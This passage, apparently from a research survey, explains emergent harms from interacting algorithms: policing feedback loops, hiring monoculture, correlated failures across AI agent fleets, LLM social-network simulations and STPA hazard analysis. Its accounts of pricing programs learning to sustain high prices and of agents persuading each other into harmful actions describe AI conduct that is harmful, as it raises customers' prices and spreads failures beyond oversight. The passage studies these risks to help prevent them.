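Police officers discover crime only where they go. If software sends them where they have discovered crime before, its predictions influence the records it learns from. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce this problem to one officer, two areas and an urn. The urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, which represent the crimes on record. Every day follows the same rule:

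1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose that a police visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in neighborhood A and 11% of the time in neighborhood B. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which would give A about 48% of the visits and B about 52%. But they prove that in their model, with probability 1, B eventually gets all of the visits.

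The reason is that a new ball depends on both the crime rate and the number of visits. If the urn contains n<sub>A</sub> red and n<sub>B</sub> black balls, and the crime rates are λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub>, the chance that the next new ball is red is

n<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> / (n<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>).

While the urn is evenly split, new balls arrive in the correct proportion of 48 to 52. When it holds 40 red balls for every 60 black, they arrive at about 38 to 62. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps growing. If the two crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so collecting more data does not bring the software to the correct even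 split.

The runaway result describes the limit, however, and patrols approach that limit very slowly when the crime rates are this close. If the areas start with equal records, a rough calculation that ignores chance shows that B's record must grow about 2,000-fold before B receives two-thirds of the visits. The shift toward B is faster if the crime rates differ more or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with estimated rates of drug crime in two districts of Oakland, California, in which each record had a 1% chance of being deleted after every round. Within 1,000 days, the simulated patrols went only to the busier district, which should have received 57% of them.

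Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because residents also report crimes in areas that no officer visits. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives B about 54% of the visits in the first example, slightly more than the correct 52%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not entirely remove the distortion. They also ran PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, on simulated Oakland data, and it remained prone to runaway feedback even with a large number of reports. Still, a police force that relies mainly on emergency calls is much less exposed to this feedback than one that relies on its own patrols.

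Their correction discounts what the officer finds in frequently visited places. After each discovery, they draw a second ball and add the new one only if the two colours differ. If 90% of patrols go to A, this discards 90% of the crimes found there and only 10% of those found in B. With patrols split 40 to 60, new red balls arrive at a rate of 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.6 and new black balls at a rate of 0.6 × 0.11 × 0.4. The patrol shares cancel out, leaving a ratio of 10 to 11. Weighting each discovery in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol has the same effect without discarding anything. Survey statisticians use this method when some people are more likely to be sampled than others.

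When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data in this way before passing them to PredPol, its simulated predictions fluctuated around the correct rates. They changed only the link between the patrols and the software, and kept the program, the crime rates and the officers' ability to find crime the same. This result is the kind of evidence for an emergent harm that the real cases in the previous section lacked, though it comes from a model.

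The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one neighbourhood, their discoveries will overstate its crime rate, and the correction will not remove that error. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is also uneven, and that their correction may fail when discoveries and reports no longer reflect actual crime.

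### Why firms adopt a tool that hurts them jointly

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same model, can make errors coincide without any feedback. The model may fail for all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also do harm when it works normally and is better than what it replaced.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make independent errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

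A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates and only the best is any good. Errors in ranking follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely for a human evaluator and 45% as likely for the algorithm, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

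| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both firms therefore choose the algorithm, each has a 43.9% chance, compared with 44.2% if both had kept their evaluators.

Two effects produce this result. First, when both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would have an independent ranking and could hire its own first choice if the first firm had passed that person over. Second, a more accurate firm is more likely to take the best candidate and leave its rival a worse pool. A firm that adopts the algorithm benefits from the extra accuracy, while its rival bears part of the harm.

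The loss in this example is tiny, and the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan report are mostly small too. In one case with three candidates, the total quality of hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result is 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, everyone gains from sharing it. Under another standard model of ranking errors, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking has no effect, and under a third model a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. Whether a real market suffers this harm therefore depends on the pattern of its errors, which cannot be determined from the theorem.

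Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) also construct cases in which hiring someone can cost more than the person produces, and a shared algorithm can then turn a joint gain into a joint loss. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) exclude such cases and show that, however many firms and sources of advice there are, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible choice of advice would achieve. They call this result reassuring, although half is a lot to lose. The guarantee also requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. If the rankings are badly biased, the loss has no limit.

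### Whom a shared tool excludes

Many critics of monoculture worry less about employers than about applicants whom a shared algorithm rejects everywhere, an objection Raghavan no longer finds convincing. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 90 firms fill 90 jobs from 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even when firms share an algorithm, rejection by one does not imply rejection by all, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the second. A shared algorithm with an extreme bias could exclude an entire social group, but so could a mixture of algorithms without such a bias, through an unlucky combination of rankings.

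The argument relies on a fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone above a certain score, people would have a better chance of being hired with many different algorithms. Lending seems closer to this case, because a bank can approve every applicant who meets its standard.

They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information, since many independent opinions are better than one. They note that a vendor could combine several algorithms into one shared tool that performs at least as well as the separate algorithms, but doubt whether this is practical. The theory also tends to assume that decision-makers who do not share a tool make independent errors. Firms that choose different language models may still share errors, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates hiring with a single model, several models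 from one company, and models chosen at random.

Markets can also respond to a monoculture. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) models a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings adjust to what AI agents do. On the first day the agents' choices coincide to an extreme degree, as the earlier theory would predict, but whether this continues depends on the market's institutions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) observes that most research has taken the employer's perspective and that evidence on the effects on applicants is lacking, even though a shared vendor links an applicant's results at one employer to the results at others.

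### A hundred agents with one fault

The risk of many agents failing at once is easier to calculate. Suppose a firm runs 100 AI agents and each fails in 1% of trials. On average, one agent fails per trial. If the failures are independent, ten or more agents fail together about once in 13 million trials. If all the failures come from one common fault, all 100 agents fail together in 1% of trials and none fail in the rest.

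A tester who examined the agents one at a time would measure a 1% failure rate in both cases. The average number of failures is also the same, so total losses over a long period might look similar. The tester would have to run the agents together to tell the two cases apart.

Even if the common fault causes only one in every hundred of each agent's failures, all 100 agents still fail together once in 10,000 trials, over a thousand times as often as ten or more independent agents would. A firm that found its agents' failures almost entirely unrelated could still badly underestimate how often they all fail at once.

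### Fleets of financial agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this reasoning into a theory of systemic risk. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. One of their examples is a fleet of trading or customer-service agents that run on the same AI model and payment infrastructure. Each agent's loss combines a part specific to that agent with a part from a common shock, such as an attack that works against the shared model. As the fleet grows, the agent-specific parts average out, but the common part does not.

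Expected shortfall measures the danger as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In one illustration, an agent's own losses average 0.15, and a common shock that adds a loss of 1 occurs 3% of the time. The expected loss is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. But the shock occurs in three of the worst five cases in every hundred, so the average loss in those five is 0.15 + 3/5 = 0.75. Adding more agents cannot reduce this figure, although a bank that pooled its agents' risks as if they were independent would expect it to shrink towards the overall average.

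Failures can also spread from agent to agent. Nagaraj and Lee borrow a threshold from the theory of epidemics. Multiply the average number of agents to which each agent is connected by the chance that a failure passes along a connection. If the result, the branching ratio β, is below 1, an outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a share S of the fleet, where S solves

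S = 1 − e<sup>−βS</sup>.

S is 31% at a ratio of 1.2 and about 80% at a ratio of 2. Dividing the fleet into four isolated segments would limit the larger outbreak to 20% of the fleet, as long as it starts in only one segment. The limit would not hold if an attacker could get into all four segments.

A safety check that covers only one kind of connection can mislead. Suppose the technical links between agents, such as shared passwords, have a branching ratio of 0.8. An inspector who looked only at those links would consider the fleet safe. But if the agents can also talk each other into harmful actions, at a ratio of 0.4, the total is 1.2, which is above the threshold, and a large outbreak becomes possible. The two ratios can be added only if persuaded agents also spread the technical fault. Nagaraj and Lee think this will usually be true when agents share a workspace, but it is an assumption.

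Nagaraj and Lee prove that running agents on different models, the usual remedy for monoculture, may not be enough if agents imitate one another more in a crisis. In their example, no two agents share a model, but each passes on 10% of its peers' average loss in calm conditions and 60% under stress. The expected loss is then 0.173, while the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 0.292, however large the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in imitation under stress a conjecture, and say experimenters could test it by giving agents conflicting information or less time.

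Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the risk of irreversible losses from a common shock, such as transfers that nobody can reverse, and that firms need to prevent such actions or limit their dependence on any one model. The conclusion about monitoring follows almost directly from their model's assumption that detection always comes after the irreversible action. That assumption would not fit a bank that could hold large transfers for an hour, though they might reasonably call the delay a form of prevention.

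All of their numbers are illustrative, and they call estimating the real ones the main unsolved problem. The probability of a common shock matters most and is the hardest to measure, because a supervisor may have seen only one fleet-wide failure or none. If that probability were 0.3% instead of 3%, the expected shortfall in their first example would fall from 0.75 to 0.21, which is not far above the agents' ordinary losses.

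## Simulations that grow a harm from local rules

Nagaraj and Lee could calculate the size of an outbreak because they treated the agents in a fleet as interchangeable. When each agent is different, remembers what happened to it and responds to particular neighbours, the equations often become too hard to solve, so researchers simulate the system instead.

One way to do this, called system dynamics, tracks totals. It describes a system as stocks, which are quantities that build up, and flows, which fill or drain them. In the San Francisco blackout, the stock could be the number of robotaxis waiting for a remote assistant. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistants clear 25 cars a minute, and that 20 new requests arrive each minute plus one for every ten cars already waiting, since waiting cars block others. With 30 cars waiting, 23 requests arrive per minute and the queue shrinks.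 With 60 waiting, 26 arrive, so the queue grows and generates still more requests. A modeller can find the tipping point, 50 cars, without representing individual streets.

An agent-based model represents each car separately. The researcher puts the cars on a map and decides what each one can observe, what rule it follows at a dark traffic signal and in what order the cars act. The computer then applies these rules round after round. Because chance affects every run, the researcher runs the simulation many times with different random numbers, then changes one rule and repeats the whole set. The results can include details that don't appear in totals, for example that a stalled car blocks twenty others at a busy junction but none in a cul-de-sac.

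The extra detail requires many more assumptions. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, recall John von Neumann's remark that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. They also report that researchers could almost never replicate agent-based models, and that some published findings turned out to result from software bugs.

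The social scientist Joshua Epstein made such models a standard of explanation. Under this standard, according to *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), nobody has explained how a pattern emerges until somebody has grown it on a computer. The modeller has to write down local rules and show that they are enough to produce the pattern, as Schelling did with his counters. But different rules can produce the same pattern, so a successful model gives a sufficient cause, not a necessary one, as Larooij and Törnberg point out.

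### Pricing programs that keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to and without communicating. In their main simulation, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round, the firms simultaneously choose their prices from 15 options between 1.43 and 1.97. If they cared only about the current round, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

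Each firm uses a program based on Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 possible combinations of last round's prices and a column for each price it could charge now. Every cell contains an estimate of the long-run profit from that choice. After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

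The next row is the one for the prices the firms have just charged, and the factor 0.95 makes later profits count slightly less. The program picks either the price with the highest estimate or, to explore, a random one. Every choice is random at first, but only about 14% are after 500,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. A session normally ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any row for 100,000 rounds.

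Across 1,000 sessions, average profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When both firms settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78, 21% above the competitive price. That 85% fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. Economists generally reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing anyone who undercuts. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, and let both follow their tables. From a starting price of 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that undercut lost more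 in those rounds than it had gained.

Most of the extra profit also disappeared if the programs gave little weight to future profits or had no memory of past prices. That is what one would expect if the threat of punishment kept prices up, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude.

### Whether punishment explains the prices

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulation with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and the same reaction to a price cut. They also forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which a human cartel would have no reason to punish. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price anyway, and prices then returned to normal as before.

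They explain this by the way the two tables fit together. Once learning stops, the tables determine which prices follow each of the 225 combinations. In 914 pairs, every combination eventually leads to the same resting prices or the same cycle, so prices return after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had observed almost the same thing in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as an ability to restart cooperation. They had also argued that their systems were not merely returning to a resting point, because after small forced cuts prices first dropped below the forced price. But prices also dropped after a forced increase, when there was no undercutting to punish, which weakens that argument.

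Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated whether undercutting could be profitable. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a firm that knew its rival's table and planned ahead could have raised its profits by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had estimated this missed profit at only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute that low estimate to counting only one-step improvements. When they retrained pairs under the original rule for ending a session, the missed profit was still 10.4%, but they retrained only five pairs.

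On their account, prices stay high because the programs stop exploring before they discover more profitable moves. In a paper after their 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious if the programs merely fail to find profitable price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses this distinction and classifies the high prices in its own model as spurious. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider the 2020 result genuine when judged against a one-round price cut but spurious when judged against the best available plan.

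Customers pay the same high price in either case, but the explanation affects what might lower it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs and allowed no further learning, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They had changed only the pairing, so the harm did not depend on either program alone. Against nine scripted rivals, the programs' prices averaged only 16% of the way to the monopoly level, so an auditor who tested one program against standard opponents would have missed the harm.

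Changing partners would not help for long if the programs kept learning. Calvano and colleagues also tried this, and extra profits fell from 85% to about 20%, but the programs regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. The number of available prices may matter too. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found 70% of the extra profit, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who stopped training after two million rounds, found prices only 24% of the way to the monopoly level. The two percentages measure different things, but the second suggests a much weaker effect. Field studies of pricing, which a later section covers, are needed to show whether anything similar happens in real markets.

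### A social network of language models

The Q-learning programs that set prices cannot argue about politics, so researchers who want simulated people to write and react to posts now often use language models as the agents. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a network of 500 users, each played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a persona drawn from a survey of American voters. At each step, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. The user's feed contained five posts from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and strangers' posts with many reposts were more likely to appear.

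After 10,000 steps, three familiar problems had appeared. About 92% of connections were between users of the same party, which gives an average score of −0.84 on an index where −1 means that all of them are. A tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was almost zero.

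Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. Their basic network does not quite show this, because half of each feed favoured popular posts. The version that showed strangers' posts chronologically is a better test. Users still sorted by party, and the advantage of partisan users grew, so the conclusion holds for those two problems. But the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, and the Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Ranking by popularity therefore seems to have caused much of the inequality.

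The chronological feed was one of six remedies they tested:

| Change | Sorting by party | Inequality of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | No improvement | Much lower | Larger |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Lower | No measurable change |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
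| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | Slightly less | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

Even the most successful remedy for sorting, which favoured empathy and reasoning, raised the share of connections between parties only from about 8% to 13%. Larooij and Törnberg blame a feedback loop. Reposts introduce users to accounts they do not yet follow, so partisan reposting influences who gains followers, and those new connections determine what users see next. They made each remedy more extreme than a real platform would accept, so they treat its effect as an upper limit, which is reasonable only if real users would react as the simulated ones did.

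### Likes and position in a news feed

When the users are themselves AI agents, a simulation can contain the same kind of agent as the system it represents. Pierucci and colleagues propose a programme of research on such systems. By "agentic microphysics" they mean the study of local interactions in which one agent's output becomes another's input. The work has five stages:

1. Identify a collective risk, such as collusion or polarisation.
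2. State exactly which local rules and conditions might be enough to produce it.
3. Run agents under those conditions, and vary them to find out which ones matter.
4. Test changes to the agents or to the rules of interaction that might prevent the harm.
5. Compare the results with data from systems in use.

The second and third stages apply Epstein's standard, and the fifth checks whether the sufficient cause is also the actual cause. Pierucci and colleagues are optimistic about prevention because the designers of a multi-agent system choose what each agent can see, in what order, and how much memory it has.

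Their example is herding, in which agents converge on the same items because of what other agents do. In a simulated feed modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, language-model agents saw 48 news items and decided which to endorse. The researchers reshuffled the items at each visit to separate an item's popularity from its position. The agents did not remember earlier visits. Depending on the condition, they saw no likes, the likes from earlier agents, or like counts set by the researchers.

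An item's position in the feed affected agents' endorsements far more than its likes did. Agents chose almost exclusively from the first few items and endorsed virtually nothing far down the feed, even items that displayed many likes. Among the first few items, they were more likely to endorse one with some likes than one with none, but additional likes made no systematic difference.

Each agent in this experiment saw a different item at the top of its feed, so a preference for the top item could not by itself make the agents converge. It could do so on a platform that showed everyone the same order. Pierucci and colleagues warn that an attacker who controlled the ranking could direct the attention of a whole population of agents. If their result is right, a designer could probably reduce this risk more by varying the order between agents than by hiding likes.

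The evidence is still thin. Pierucci and colleagues summarise the experiment from an unpublished manuscript, do not give the number of agents or name the models, and have not yet compared the experiment with a real network.

### Checking a simulation against the world

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used 13,835 language-model agents to represent human users and found a similar preference for the top of the feed. With an unmodified feed of 40 posts, 70% of the agents' reactions went to the first three positions. People also favour the top, but they scroll, whereas a language model receives the whole feed as one long text and may weight some parts more heavily than others. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect.

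If the agents represent people, this quirk is a flaw in the simulation. In the experiment by Pierucci and colleagues, the agents represent only themselves, so the quirk may be a real cause of herding, but only if agents on a real platform receive their feeds in the same form.

Language models may also reproduce historical events from their training text when the researcher thinks they are generating them from the interaction, as Larooij and Törnberg warn in their review of 35 simulations. One study they describe had models play countries in a war and checked the resulting alliances against history, but the models could have reproduced the correct alliances from their training text.

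Larooij and Törnberg's own simulated social network is open to the same objection. Text about American politics often describes partisan echo chambers, so a model playing a Republican might follow other Republicans because it learned that pattern from such text. The researchers obtained similar results with two other language models, but those had probably learned from much the same kind of text. They present their findings as a starting point for further research.

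Simulated people may also be too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation in behaviour found less of it among simulated people than in human populations. This could exaggerate herding, because fewer dissenters would interrupt it. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of the discussion site Reddit in which agents were more inclined than people to copy an initial like or dislike.

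A researcher can check fairly easily whether a result depends on arbitrary choices. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agents received the same persona either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, but it was 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had little effect.

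Someone who had tested only DeepSeek would have considered the simulation robust. Ye and colleagues recommend testing several models and variations, and checking claims about policy most strictly. Such checks can expose an accidental result, but they cannot show that a stable result has been explained correctly. For example, the high prices in the pricing simulation were replicated, but the explanation for them came into question.

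Comparisons with field data are less common. Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies relied entirely on whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, and that even the most rigorous checks were inadequate. Some studies compare simulated posts or decisions with those of real social media users. Pierucci and colleagues also cite a study that compared a simulated technology forum with real data on activity, network structure and content.

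Li and colleagues also compared the effect of an intervention in their simulation with the results of an earlier field experiment, in which Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. In the field experiment, news rose by 12.0 percentage points as a share of what people were shown and by 16.3 points as a share of what they watched, a ratio of 1.36. In the simulation, replacing two posts in each feed with news raised the share of news in the feed by 4.9 points and in the agents' reactions by 6.6 points, a ratio of 1.33. With four posts replaced, the ratio was 1.11.

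The agreement is close, but the test is easy to pass. Users who picked posts at random would produce a ratio of 1, because the share of news in their choices would rise exactly as much as the share in their feeds. The simulation's most striking result was that moving the two news posts to the top increased reactions to news about sevenfold, and Li and colleagues know of no comparable experiment with people. Their agents also received randomly generated feeds that did not depend on other agents' actions. The comparison therefore tests how individuals react to a changed feed, but not the feedback between users that would produce an emergent harm.

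## Hazard analysis from safety engineering

Hazard analysis works backwards from a dangerous state, whereas a simulation works forwards from local rules. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a form of hazard analysis for systems that combine machines, software and people. It is based on her view that safety is a property of the whole system, and that accidents can happen even when no part has failed.

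### Accidents without a broken part

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when Washington State's car ferries came to a halt because nobody could drive the rental cars off them. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry. The ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. As with Waymo's honking cars, each part worked as intended but the parts interacted badly, and the harm was only a nuisance.

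Engineers using older methods of hazard analysis look for chains of failures. In one of the handbook's examples, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. An engineer can estimate the probability of each step, combine these into a probability of injury, and lower it by putting a barrier somewhere in the chain. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone, if there are no feedback loops between them, and if studying their interactions two at a time is enough. The failures must also be random enough to have a probability. Leveson argues that software and people do not meet this condition. A program with a mistaken instruction will carry it out every time the conditions that trigger it occur.

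The Mars Polar Lander is a more serious example. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A tester who checked the software against its requirements would have passed it, so calling the software a faulty part doesn't help anyone find the fault.

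Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her example, if every airline chose its own best schedule, too many planes might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. Air traffic controllers keep the planes apart, even though this gives some airlines a worse route. In her model, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when the controls on such interactions are inadequate. By "control" she means anything that keeps behaviour within safe limits, including physical design, procedures, laws, courts, insurance and workplace culture.

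After studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful people are. He called these accidents "normal". They happen in systems that interact in ways their operators cannot foresee or follow, and that are so tightly coupled that nobody has time to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add further interactions. Perrow thought society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

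One of the handbook's cases fits Perrow's point about safety devices. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so designers lock them until sensors register weight on the wheels. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that the sensors did not respond. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Because the reversers were still locked, the plane accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

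Perrow could regard such an accident as an inevitable result of using a complex machine, while Leveson would say that somebody should have asked in advance when the lock might do harm. They disagree about whether analysts can find enough of these interactions in time. Leveson writes that her method lets engineers identify problems early in development that they previously discovered only in operation. The accidents in the handbook are not enough to resolve this disagreement, because they are all ones that nobody prevented.

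### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's procedure is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps. An analyst could apply them to the San Francisco blackout, when robotaxis waiting for remote assistants blocked fire engines, as follows:

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death in a fire. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "driverless cars block a road that emergency vehicles need". It should not mention a broken part, because that would rule out other causes too early. Turning the hazard round gives a safety constraint: driverless cars must not block such a road.
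2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback comes back. The company decides how many assistants to employ, the assistants answer the cars' requests, and the software drives the cars. The number of unanswered requests is feedback that the company needs.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For example, it may be safe for a car to wait for an assistant's confirmation at a dark traffic signal if the answer takes seconds, but not if it takes twenty minutes.
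4. Write scenarios that explain how an unsafe action could occur, or how people or machines might fail to carry out a safe one. In one scenario, the company sets its rules for confirmation when the fleet is small and keeps them as the fleet grows.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and lists four kinds of control error for the third step. A controller can take a wrong action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or continue for too long or stop too soon. The fourth step can draw on Dobbe's four conditions for any controller to do its job: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it works.

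Missing feedback can make a controller's mistake look like carelessness. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real plane's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not show this, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Leveson and Thomas conclude that the best solution was to change the software, rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

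### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2005 the Netherlands introduced an income-dependent benefit to help parents pay for childcare. The tax authority, which administered the benefit, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, according to an early count by the Dutch data protection authority that Dobbe cites. Many families fell deeply into debt and had to sell homes or cars, and there were forced divorces and suicides. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet called the affair a black page in the history of Dutch government and resigned in January 2021.

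The losses in an STPA of this case would include families' income, homes and equal treatment. The method allows equal treatment to be included. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking that AI meets ethical requirements, counts loss of fairness as a loss. A suitable hazard would be "the tax authority demands far more from a family than the family wrongly received". The corresponding constraints are that demands stay in proportion to errors and that families can have a wrong decision corrected before it does lasting damage.

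The control structure had at least six parts:

| Part of the system | What it could do | Feedback it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Write the rules on benefits and fraud | Whether parents could follow the rules, and what happened when they made mistakes |
| Tax authority's managers | Decide how strictly to check claims and recover money | How large the demands were compared with the errors |
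| Risk-scoring model | Flag applications for checking | Whether the flagged families had committed fraud or made an honest mistake |
| Caseworkers | Examine claims and demand repayment | Why the model had flagged a family, and the family's explanation |
| Courts | Overturn or reduce a demand | What full repayment would do to the family |
| Families | Correct their details and appeal | What exactly was wrong with their application |

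The most damaging control action was the demand for full repayment. In answers published in the Tweede Kamer's *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024), a later parliamentary committee of inquiry gave examples of small errors that had led to this demand, including a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate, a missing signature and incomplete proof of payment. A parent who could not document the last few hundred euros of a bill could therefore owe the whole year's benefit.

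Courts were slow to correct this. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, more than fourteen years after the benefit began. A similar correction in the Netherlands' wider social security system took less than two years. From January 2013, agencies by default fined people who broke the benefit rules 100% of the sum involved. In November 2014, another appeal court, the Centrale Raad van Beroep, ruled that the fine must depend on how serious the violation was and how far the person was to blame.

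Feedback to the legislature was also poor. The committee cites an earlier parliamentary inquiry into government agencies in general, which found that staff might consider a measure unworkable, but each higher level of the organisation reported it more favourably. If an agency said that a measure was workable under certain conditions, its answer often became an unconditional "yes".

These gaps help explain how the harm grew. A small mistake led to a large demand, the demand led to debt, and a family in debt was less able to fight the decision. A demand upheld in court would have looked to the tax authority like evidence that its policy was sound. Court review should have provided the feedback that stopped such demands, but it could instead encourage more of them.

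### What the model contributed

In 2020, the data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality as an indicator in its risk-scoring model. The model therefore influenced who came under suspicion, and did so in a discriminatory way, but it did not determine how much a family had to repay.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the model flags 100 families who each received €10,000 and made a mistake worth €200. They would owe €20,000 in total if they repaid only what they wrongly received, but €1 million, fifty times as much, under the all-or-nothing rule. Removing nationality from the model might spread this burden more fairly, but each flagged family would still owe €10,000. A model better at finding small mistakes would make matters worse, because more families would have to repay everything.

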